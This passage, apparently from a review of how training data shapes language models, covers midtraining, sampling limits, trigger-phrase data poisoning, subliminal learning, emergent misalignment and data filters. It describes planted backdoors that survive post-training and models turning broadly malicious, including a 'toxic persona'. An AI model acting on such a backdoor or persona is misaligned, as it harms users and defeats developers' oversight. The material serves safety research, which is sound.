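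In other experiments, earlier text strongly affected what models learned from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, fine-tuned two models on the same conversations about preferring some cheeses to others. One had already been trained on documents that explained those preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by American origin. The first came to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. In tests similar to Claude's, midtraining on a set of principles followed by matching conversations cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning that included written reasoning achieved similar results when there was enough of it.

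Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found that models with similar scores on ordinary tests can respond differently to the same DPO training. They gave copies of a 1-billion-parameter model different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, then fine-tuned them all the same way. After fine-tuning, the copy given safety text and the copy given web text scored within about a point of each other on refusals, ability and following instructions. After identical DPO, the rate at which they refused harmful requests fell by 24.0 percentage points in the safety copy and 32.2 in the web copy.

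### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many ways that their results are not as contradictory as they look.

| Study | Model | Text added before post-training | Training afterwards | Did the effect last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | About 5.5 billion tokens | Fine-tuning and DPO, including safety data | Yes, for good examples |
| OpenAI | Size of o4-mini | 340 million tokens | Reasoning and coding, no safety data | Only near the documents |
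| Baines and colleagues | Up to 110 billion | 190 million tokens in the main test | Examples with or without a conflict | Yes without conflict, no with it |
| Li and colleagues | 32 billion | 41 million tokens | Conversations that matched the documents | Yes |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 8 billion | 5 million tokens | Unrelated instructions | No |
| Lu and colleagues | 1 billion | 500 million tokens | Fine-tuning, then DPO or reinforcement learning | Yes, if the text came last |

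The studies disagree partly because some of their tests resembled the documents more closely than others. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's experiment, where the same models differed on questions like those in the documents but not in agent tasks. Tice and colleagues used only two-choice questions, so their models might also have looked alike in agent tasks. But resemblance cannot be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues found large effects in agent tasks that resembled neither their documents nor their conversations.

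What the later training teaches seems at least as important. Earlier text influenced the model most where fine-tuning agreed with it or left the choice open, and least where fine-tuning contradicted it. The type of training matters too. When Baines and colleagues replaced fine-tuning on ambiguous examples with reinforcement learning in which the model wrote out no reasoning, the advantage from charter documents fell from 34 percentage points to 8. A model that wrote out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

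The order and quantity of training data also matter. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the safety text protected refusals only if it came last. The protection almost vanished when the same 500 million tokens followed about 4 trillion tokens of earlier training instead of 49 billion. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), attacks succeeded 22.8% of the time when safety data was added to fine-tuning, but 7.5% when the same data was used in midtraining. Ordinary fine-tuning after midtraining lowered the rate to 5.4%.

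Some results may be fragile. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used midtraining to teach a model that bad behaviour belongs only in a marked context, then fine-tuned it on harmful advice inside that context. Outside that context, the 120-billion-parameter model gave harmful advice about 21% of the time, compared with 49% without the midtraining. The method did not work reliably on models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family, which suggests it depends on the training settings.

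Nobody has yet separated these factors properly. OpenAI's experiment differed from Tice and colleagues' in model size, amount of added text, later training and most of the tests. Putting the 6.9-billion-parameter models through reasoning training, or the OpenAI models through ordinary fine-tuning and DPO, would show much more than another experiment that changes all of these at once.

### Feedback that generalises

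Feedback from familiar situations may also guide the model in unfamiliar ones. The strongest evidence so far that this can work comes from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, which OpenAI published in June 2026. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, each with criteria for a good answer. They trained one model with these conversations as 5% of its reinforcement learning data and another with only the usual data, using the same amount of computation for both.

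The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and it did significantly worse on three evaluations. In a stricter test, where the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating on code.

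The model also held up better when the team later fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. Ji and colleagues had found that models given more good training deteriorated faster. Their models were much smaller and learned from at most 10,000 examples of a single trait, so both results could be right. Jagadeesh and colleagues say they have not isolated the cause of the added resistance.

Bad behaviour can spread in the same way, and the pretraining data may affect how far it spreads. In an artificial setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of bad responses in pretraining and then fine-tuned models to misbehave in one narrow area. On the hardest task, increasing that share from about a third to 100% raised misbehaviour in other areas from 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, the increase made little difference.

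Outside the situations covered by feedback training, a model's behaviour therefore depends on both the corpus and how the feedback generalises, and the two interact, so the model does not simply fall back on the corpus. The argument's conclusion that unreviewed text governs some behaviour still holds, but developers cannot tell which behaviour from the corpus or the feedback data. They have to test the model, and tests, like feedback, cover only a sample of situations. Tests are most likely to miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, including behaviour that someone has deliberately planted to survive post-training.

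## Rare and harmless-looking data that sampling misses

A developer who cannot read a whole corpus can read a random sample of it. If the sample is clean, the developer can calculate a statistical upper limit on the amount of bad text in the rest, but the limit is loose enough that a few hundred bad documents could remain. Other harmful data would get through even if someone read every line, because each example looks harmless and the damage appears only in a model trained on thousands of them.

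### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a fraction p of the documents in a corpus is bad and someone reads n of them at random. Each document is good with probability 1 − p, so the whole sample is clean with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest fault rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, set that probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

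The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. This gives the rule of three. If n random items show no fault, the fault rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations without complications. A surgeon with 100 such operations can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

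Suppose a corpus of 10 billion documents contains 250 bad ones, the number that was enough to plant a behaviour in a model in an experiment described below. The table assumes that a reader spends one minute on each document and works 2,000 hours a year.

| Documents read | Reading time | Bad documents that a clean sample cannot rule out | Chance of meeting at least one of the 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
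| 1,000 | 17 hours | 30 million | 0.0025% |
| 100,000 | 10 months | 300,000 | 0.25% |
| 1 million | 8 years | 30,000 | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 83 years | 3,000 | 22% |
| 120 million | 1,000 years | 250 | 95% |

A random sample of a million documents sounds thorough, but it will miss all 250 bad ones about 39 times out of 40.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that readers recognise every bad document they see. If readers recognise only a fraction s of them, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(s · n). At s = 10%, a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 250 would take about 1.2 billion documents and 10,000 working years. At s = 0, no sample is large enough. The same problem arises in medicine, where *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

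### Where a small sample is enough

Sampling works much better for common faults. CommonPool is a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned web images, built for research on image models. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues searched a random 0.1% of it for personal information.

To count résumés, the researchers used software to extract the text from 12.8 million images, then searched it for keywords. The search found 3,634 images that they could still download. They looked at these and kept 805 that showed a legible résumé or cover letter and were not obviously fake. They then looked for each applicant online and counted only the 168 documents for which at least three details matched, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year.

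Multiplying by 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 for the whole dataset. The random error in a count is roughly its square root, here 13, so the usual 95% margin would be about 25 either way, or 25,000 after scaling up. Hong and colleagues reported a wider range, 136,000 to 200,000, because they were making several estimates at once.

Hong and colleagues needed even fewer images to check the dataset's privacy protection. CommonPool's creators had run a face detector over the images so that the download program could blur every face. The researchers ran a second detector on 100,000 random images and inspected the 1,445 in which only the second detector found a face. Of these, 854 showed real people. At that rate, the blurring misses faces in 100 to 119 million images across the dataset, although most of the faces are small.

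The precision of such an estimate depends on the number of cases found and hardly at all on the fraction of the dataset examined. With k cases, the relative error is about 1/√k, or 8% for the résumés and 3% for the faces, even though the faces came from a sample of only one in every 128,000 images. But if CommonPool contained 250 dangerous images, even the larger sample of 12.8 million would have a 78% chance of containing none.

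Both estimates are probably too low because the keyword search missed some résumés, particularly those in languages other than English, and the second detector must have missed some faces. The margins of error don't account for these misses, since they cover only chance variation in sampling.

### Searching for known material

Looking where rare material is likely to be is a far more efficient way to find it than sampling. LAION-5B is a dataset of 5.8 billion image links with captions, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset included links to images of child sexual abuse.

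An outsider had alerted Thiel's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory to suspicious material, but the first sample they checked produced no matches, as Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The team then narrowed the search:

1. LAION's own classifier had already given every image a score for how likely it was to be unsafe. The team took the images with the highest scores.
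2. They submitted the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images.
3. They used the confirmed matches to find similar images elsewhere in the dataset, and checked those as well.
4. They ran another classifier to find abuse images that were not yet on any list.

According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), researchers examined more than 32 million entries and validated 1,008 images. A Canadian child-protection organisation verified the matches, so the researchers never had to view them.

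That is about one image in 5.8 million. A random sample of 100,000, which was large enough for the faces in CommonPool, would have had less than a 2% chance of including even one. A random sample of 32 million would have included about six on average. Finding six would have shown that the dataset had a problem, but removing them would have left nearly all of these images in place.

LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it at once and published a cleaned version in August 2024. It compared the entries with more than 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, including the original 1,008 (LAION, 2024). If LAION had removed only those links, anyone with both versions could have identified them by comparing the two, so it also removed tens of millions of other entries.

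The number of such images in the dataset is still disputed. Thiel's gut feeling was two to five times the number found, partly because about 30% of the links his team checked no longer worked. LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound and rejects larger extrapolations. But that bound covers only images those organisations had already listed, since a new image has no fingerprint to match. Neither side drew a random sample, so neither can give a margin of error. Hong and colleagues could give one for the résumés because they ran their keyword search inside a random sample. A developer who wanted to remove bad material and estimate how much was left would need both a targeted search and a random sample.

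A targeted search also requires some idea of what to look for. Thiel started with fingerprints of known images and a classifier's scores. Someone looking for text planted to make a model misbehave when a particular phrase appears in its input has no such starting point, because only the attacker knows the phrase.

### Count and share

Earlier research on poisoned documents, which are placed in training data to plant a chosen behaviour, assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that would be 15 billion tokens, which would be hard to add unnoticed. If an attack's success depended on this share, attacks would become harder as corpora grew.

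Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. The documents were designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100.

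The larger models trained on far more clean text, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had needed the same share of tokens at every model size, attacking the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

Two further sets of experiments gave the same result. In one, the team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, they poisoned fine-tuning data, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

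A plausible explanation is that clean text almost never contains the phrase, so even a large amount of it dilutes the poisoned documents without contradicting them. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, good labels covered prompts similar to those with flawed labels and largely outweighed the flawed ones. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of updates on poisoned examples to learn the behaviour. They also cite evidence that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset some of the dilution.

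Even a careful reviewer who reads the whole corpus may miss some harmful documents, and how much harm those can do depends on whether they all teach the model the same thing. The 250 documents worked together because each one linked the same phrase to the same behaviour, and there is no reason to expect that of 250 unrelated bad pages. An imperfect review can still help, because a reviewer who caught 95% of the 250 would leave about 12, and even 100 were too few to work.

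The result has several limits:

- Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, which the team chose partly because they are easy to measure during pretraining. A more complicated behaviour may need more documents.
- The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. OLMo 3's pretraining corpus is about 23 times as large, so applying the finding to current models means extrapolating a long way.
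- The poisoned documents were already in the training data. A real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters.
- Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching behaviour. It faded at different speeds in different runs, and the team had too few runs to say why.
- The pretrained models did not go through post-training, which might have removed the behaviour.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported in October that a behaviour planted in pretraining could survive ordinary post-training, and that capability tests did not reveal it.

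### Traits passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has no apparent connection with the trait. A well-informed reader may find nothing to object to in such output, whereas a poisoned document contains something that reader could object to.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with small open models. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never saw the instruction about the animal. Before fine-tuning, the student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers to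 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" After fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher told to love wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50%.

A reader could not reject "412, 533, 654" for promoting wolves, because the information is in the statistics of thousands of such lists. Instructing the teacher model to love wolves slightly changes which numbers it is likely to produce. If the student began as a copy of the same model, the easiest way for it to match those probabilities may be to acquire the fondness for wolves that produced them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reviews work that traced the transfer to a few "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different traits would have produced different numbers. When researchers excluded those tokens from training, most of the effect disappeared.

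Later work suggests the effect is narrower than it first seemed. It depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, so a student trained on text from an unrelated model should not pick it up. Nief and colleagues found that it also depends on how the student is trained. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest when that set was neither very small nor very large, and it vanished when they trained all the parameters. Context mattered too. The student that mentioned wolves half the time had the same standing instructions in training and in the test, and the figure fell to 13% when the researchers left them out of the test.

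Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, which they fine-tuned through the company's online service. OpenAI does not disclose which method the service uses, so it is unclear whether Nief and colleagues' explanation covers those results. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes the effect as apparently brittle, but cites work in which hidden traits passed to a model through the selection of its data.

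Subliminal learning is a minor concern for web text. It matters more for synthetic data, particularly when a developer uses one model's output to train another from the same base, as in Constitutional AI. A person could approve every example in such a dataset and still not know everything a model would learn from it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues described an effect called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers, including some about harming or controlling people, to questions unrelated to code. A reviewer might well have rejected the examples as bad programming, but would have had little reason to expect that keeping them would lead to anything worse than insecure programs.

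In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and showed that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also causes it. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly. The team traced much of the change to patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to types of character. Strengthening one of these, which they called a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misbehave too, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced the misbehaviour.

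This suggests that the training examples strengthen a character the model had already learned from its corpus. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of similar characters and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Reviewers who read every document would have had no good reason to remove these stories, since a corpus without villains would lack much of the world's fiction.

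The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions and the model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the well-known 20% misalignment rate came from eight questions that the original team selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models they found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

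The broad misalignment also appeared late in training, usually after the models had learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven training runs that showed the effect, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. This helps developers who test for misalignment during fine-tuning, but those who don't suspect the data have less reason to test.

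When Wang and colleagues mixed correct answers with incorrect ones, the degree of misalignment depended on the fraction that were incorrect, whereas the share of poisoned documents did not matter. This is probably because the good examples covered the same sort of question as the bad ones and so taught the model the opposite lesson. After a model was trained on insecure code, further training on only about 200 good examples removed the misalignment completely.

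Ordinary human writing seems much less dangerous than these artificial datasets. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment from human-written data only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on the villainous web documents themselves did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning them on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did.

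The risk is therefore greatest in the later stages of training, where developers use many model-written examples and the datasets are sometimes small enough for people to read. Reading them would help only if reviewers also removed subtle errors, because in experiments by Wang and colleagues, subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

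## Automatic filters for training data

A filter is an automatic rule or classifier that removes documents, or individual tokens, before training. Filters can check every document in a corpus, including rare ones that a person reading random samples would almost certainly miss. Developers already use them to discard most of the web text they collect.

Filters usually apply human judgement indirectly. People define the text they want to keep or remove, a large language model or a small team labels a sample of documents by that definition, and a classifier small enough to run on the whole dataset learns to imitate the labels. People may label very few documents themselves. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), researchers scored 50 Romanian web pages by hand and added 50 translated pages that already had scores. They used these 100 pages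 only to choose the language model that would label a larger set, and the final classifier learned from that model's labels.

### How FineWeb-Edu was built

FineWeb-Edu is a public dataset of educational web pages, and its construction is unusually well documented. It starts from FineWeb, a cleaned selection from Common Crawl, which is a public archive of the web. *GneissWeb* (2025) and *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describe the main steps:

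1. Simple rules removed adult sites, pages that did not appear to be in English, repetitive text and near-duplicates. This left 15 trillion tokens.
2. The developers wrote instructions for scoring a page's educational value from 0 to 5.
3. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large language model from Meta, scored 460,000 random pages.
4. A small classifier learned to predict those scores.
5. The classifier scored all 15 trillion tokens, which took 6,000 hours of work on H100 processors.
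6. The developers kept the pages with a score of at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. A threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion.

Those 6,000 hours are a tiny fraction of the 780 million that people would need to read the same text. The filter also worked as intended. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu matched the final score of a model trained on almost ten times as many tokens from another open dataset.

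Some of the definition is lost when models apply it. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026), students scored 100 pages using the same instructions as a Llama model, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower. The researchers had picked pages whose classifier scores were easy to change, so the gap may be smaller on typical pages.

They also tested the classifier, which has 110 million parameters and takes at most 512 tokens at a time. A language model rewrote 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across this classifier and two similar ones, about 5–7% of pages went from failing the threshold of 3 to passing it. Some of that rise may be deserved, since a clearly organised page is easier to learn from. But someone who wants a page to enter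 a corpus can also improve its chances by changing only the style.

FineWeb-Edu's classifier is a quality filter, which selects text that should make a model more capable, whereas a safety filter removes text that could teach a model something dangerous. A well-written paper on making a virus more transmissible might score 5 for educational value, while a page of advertising spam would pass any filter for weapons. A quality filter can let through some spam without much harm, but a safety filter has less room for error. Dangerous text is also much rarer than low-quality text, so even a low false-positive rate can mean that most of what a safety filter flags is harmless.

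### The base-rate problem

Suppose a corpus has 10 billion documents and one million of them are harmful. A safety filter with a recall of 95% catches 950,000 of the harmful documents and leaves 50,000 in the corpus. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also wrongly removes 1% of the harmless documents, or about 100 million.

The share of removed documents that are really harmful is the filter's precision. If p is the share of the corpus that is harmful, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

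precision = r · p / (r · p + f · (1 − p)).

Here p is 0.0001, so the precision is about 0.9%. The filter throws away about 105 harmless documents for every harmful one it catches. Precision is this low because harmless documents outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1. Even with perfect recall, it would be under 1%.

False positives can matter even to a developer that already discards nine-tenths of its text for quality and might not mind losing another 1%, because they are rarely spread evenly. A filter for biological weapons makes most of its mistakes on text about microbiology, vaccines and public health, so a model could lose much of its training data on those subjects even if the corpus hardly shrank.

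A stricter threshold for removal filters out fewer harmless documents but misses more harmful ones, and a looser threshold does the opposite. Developers therefore often filter in stages, running a test that takes little compute on every document and a more accurate test on those it flags. Suppose a list of keywords flags 98% of the harmful documents and 8% of the harmless ones. A classifier then examines only the flagged documents and confirms 97% of the harmful ones.

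| Filter | Documents the classifier reads | Harmful documents left | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 10 billion | 50,000 | 100 million | 0.9% |
| Keywords alone | None | 20,000 | 800 million | 0.1% |
| Keywords, then a classifier that wrongly confirms 1% | 801 million | 49,400 | 8 million | 10.6% |
| Keywords, then a classifier that wrongly confirms 10% | 801 million | 49,400 | 80 million | 1.2% |

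The last row may be more realistic, because the harmless documents that reach the classifier are those that most resemble harmful ones. Filtering in stages also lowers recall. The filter removes a harmful document only if every stage flags it, so the recalls multiply to about 0.95 (0.98 × 0.97). A harmful document in a language the keyword list doesn't cover never reaches the classifier.

With the better classifier, people could even take over the last stage and read all 9 million documents marked for removal. At a minute each, this would take about 75 working years and cost $3 million at $20 an hour, which a large company could easily afford. The readers could keep the 8 million harmless documents. They would not find any of the 49,400 harmful ones still in the corpus, because they would read only what the filter had marked.

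### Removing dangerous knowledge

Whether a filter with such errors is worth having depends on how much a model learns from what gets through. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of this. It studies open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Post-training is a weak protection for these models because a user can often undo it with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The team therefore tested whether it would be safer never to teach the model the dangerous material. They used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology with both peaceful and dangerous uses, as a harmless substitute for real weapons knowledge.

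Their filter has two stages, like the one in the table. A language model compiled a blocklist from 24,453 documents on the target topics, and the filter flagged any document containing at least two of the listed terms. A classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents then examined the flagged ones. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The "strong" version removed everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The "weak" version used the classifier in midtraining, where it cleared nearly half of the flagged documents and reduced removals to 4.96%. The classifier added less than 1% to the training computation.

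When the models answered the WMDP-Bio questions without seeing the options, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by existing post-training methods. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker. They think collecting good data would be harder, since WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and questions.

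The protection has a large gap, because a filtered model could answer questions about a relevant paper well when given its abstract. A model with a search tool might therefore look up what the filter removed. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up, closed this gap. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The team also tried teaching models false biology, using papers that Claude had rewritten with errors, but this often raised the filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio.

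Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several classifiers and trained models from scratch on the filtered data. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Scores on ordinary science, code and prose did not fall significantly. The effect is modest, and even the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge.

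Chen and colleagues' most useful finding is that filters can score well on synthetic test documents and still fail on real training data. They had no labelled documents, so they had Claude write harmful and harmless ones. On these, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet given written rules had an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. (F1 combines recall and precision, and 1 is perfect.) Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used it as a second stage after the small model. Filtering with this combination slightly increased dangerous knowledge instead of reducing it. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the documents Claude wrote.

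A good score on such a test can also hide the base-rate problem. If half of the test documents are harmful, a classifier can reach an F1 of 0.94 with a false-positive rate of 6%. In a corpus where one document in 10,000 is harmful, it would then remove more than 600 harmless documents for each harmful one it caught. Developers can use a stricter threshold on the real corpus to reduce these false positives. Chen and colleagues checked samples of the text their filter had flagged and found the kind of text it was meant to catch, but that check did not cover the harmful documents the filter missed.

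### Filtering words instead of documents

Much of the waste comes from having to keep or discard a whole document. If an article about water-saving greenhouses mentions *E. coli* once, a filter that removes medical knowledge must either discard the article or keep the mention. Models can also learn from small fragments. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, some of which contained a few words of French, and researchers could later get it to produce basic French.

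Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, as a stand-in for separating dangerous knowledge from related useful knowledge. In one version, medical tokens stayed in the text, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced the tokens, so the model never saw them.

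They labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable topics. They found 600 medical features in one of Google's Gemma models and marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, along with related neighbouring tokens. They then trained a classifier with 224 million parameters on these labels and used it to filter the whole corpus. This method could remove the whole phrase "insert the catheter", while a keyword list might remove only "catheter".

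Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. With medical tokens blanked out of its training data, it predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and an AI judge rated their free-form answers to medical questions correct 10 to 20 times less often. Performance fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are far larger than these.

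Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model, trained without medical tokens, learned this better than the unfiltered model, refusing about twice as many new medical questions without refusing more ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering learned it badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. However, token filtering made models worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily permit questions about one branch and forbid questions about another.

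When the pair flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate noticeably weakened the filter. A looser threshold can compensate by removing much more text, including harmless text. A large enough model can relearn the harmless material from what is left, but this takes more computation, and every model they trained this way did somewhat worse on ordinary text.

### When more data beats better data

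The case for quality filters looks weaker than it did a few years ago. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that with enough computation, models do best without a quality filter. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They trained models of many sizes on each version, repeating the data as often as it helped, and measured how well the models predicted clean and educational text.

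Small models did best on filtered data, but from about 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on all the data eventually overtook all the others. When the team then added junk text, random strings of letters barely harmed large models, and web pages with their words shuffled helped them. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn something from it.

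Unfiltered text needed more passes to overtake filtered text as the corpus grew. With a billion-parameter model, it overtook RefinedWeb, one of the filtered versions, after about one pass through the 670 million tokens. With 2 billion tokens it needed three passes, and with 10 billion it needed ten. Larger models needed fewer passes. Mohri and colleagues estimate from these trends that, for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They put the largest training runs so far near 5 × 10²⁶, about 2,000 times less. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the small experiments, and the team expects filtering to remain useful wherever computing power is the limiting factor.

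The experiment did not test for dangerous knowledge or bad behaviour, so it is not evidence against safety filters. If anything, it is a reason to use them, because a model that can learn from shuffled web pages can presumably also learn from badly written instructions for making a weapon. Quality filters that discard most of the web must also remove some harmful pages by accident, so a developer who stopped using them would have to catch those pages some other way.

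Mohri and colleagues also distinguish junk from false information. Enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would teach a model of any size the wrong capital. They searched Common Crawl for pages relevant to exam questions in four subjects and found at least ten times as many pages supporting the right answer as contradicting it. This is reassuring about common facts, but it does not rule out planted falsehoods on subjects that few pages discuss.

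### Bad text that makes a model easier to correct

Removing bad text can also backfire. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, a 2025 paper by Li, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, argues that a model trained on some toxic text develops a better internal representation of toxicity. In Mohri and colleagues' summary of the argument, this makes toxic behaviour easier to remove in post-training. Other researchers found that models trained on data without harmful content were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers, even after safety training. Tice and colleagues' main result fits this pattern, since their examples of badly behaved AIs did no lasting harm.

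This seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between knowledge and propensities (tendencies to behave in a certain way). A filter can keep a model from learning a laboratory technique, which is precise and appears in few documents, but rudeness needs no special knowledge, and a model can piece it together from ordinary language. They examined models that other researchers had trained without harmful text and found that the filtering did not reliably make the models harder to fine-tune towards bad behaviour.

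Rathi and Radford give a possible mechanism. A model trained without medical text can refuse medical questions just by detecting unfamiliar words. Toxic sentences use mostly familiar words, so a model must be trained on such sentences to learn to recognise them.

The distinction is plausible but not yet well tested, and hard to apply to misaligned AI. Rathi and Radford propose removing papers that explain how a model could deceive its developers or evade monitoring, as do Chen and colleagues. By the reasoning in *Deep Ignorance*, such a filter might do little about a model's willingness to deceive, but still usefully keep the model from learning how a particular monitoring system works.

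### Whose text gets removed

Automatic filters can remove harmless writing about sex, race or illness. An early example is C4, a web dataset whose creators removed pages that contained any word on a list of sexual terms. Dodge and colleagues showed in 2021 that such lists also remove harmless writing by gay and transgender people, sex educators and others, because they match words regardless of context.

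Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested that list and three other filters on sentences from about 100,000 web documents. Among the sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, the word list flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. The figures were 61% for women and 47% for men. Because these rates leave out sentences that no filter flagged, they don't measure how likely a sentence about each group is to be removed from a corpus.

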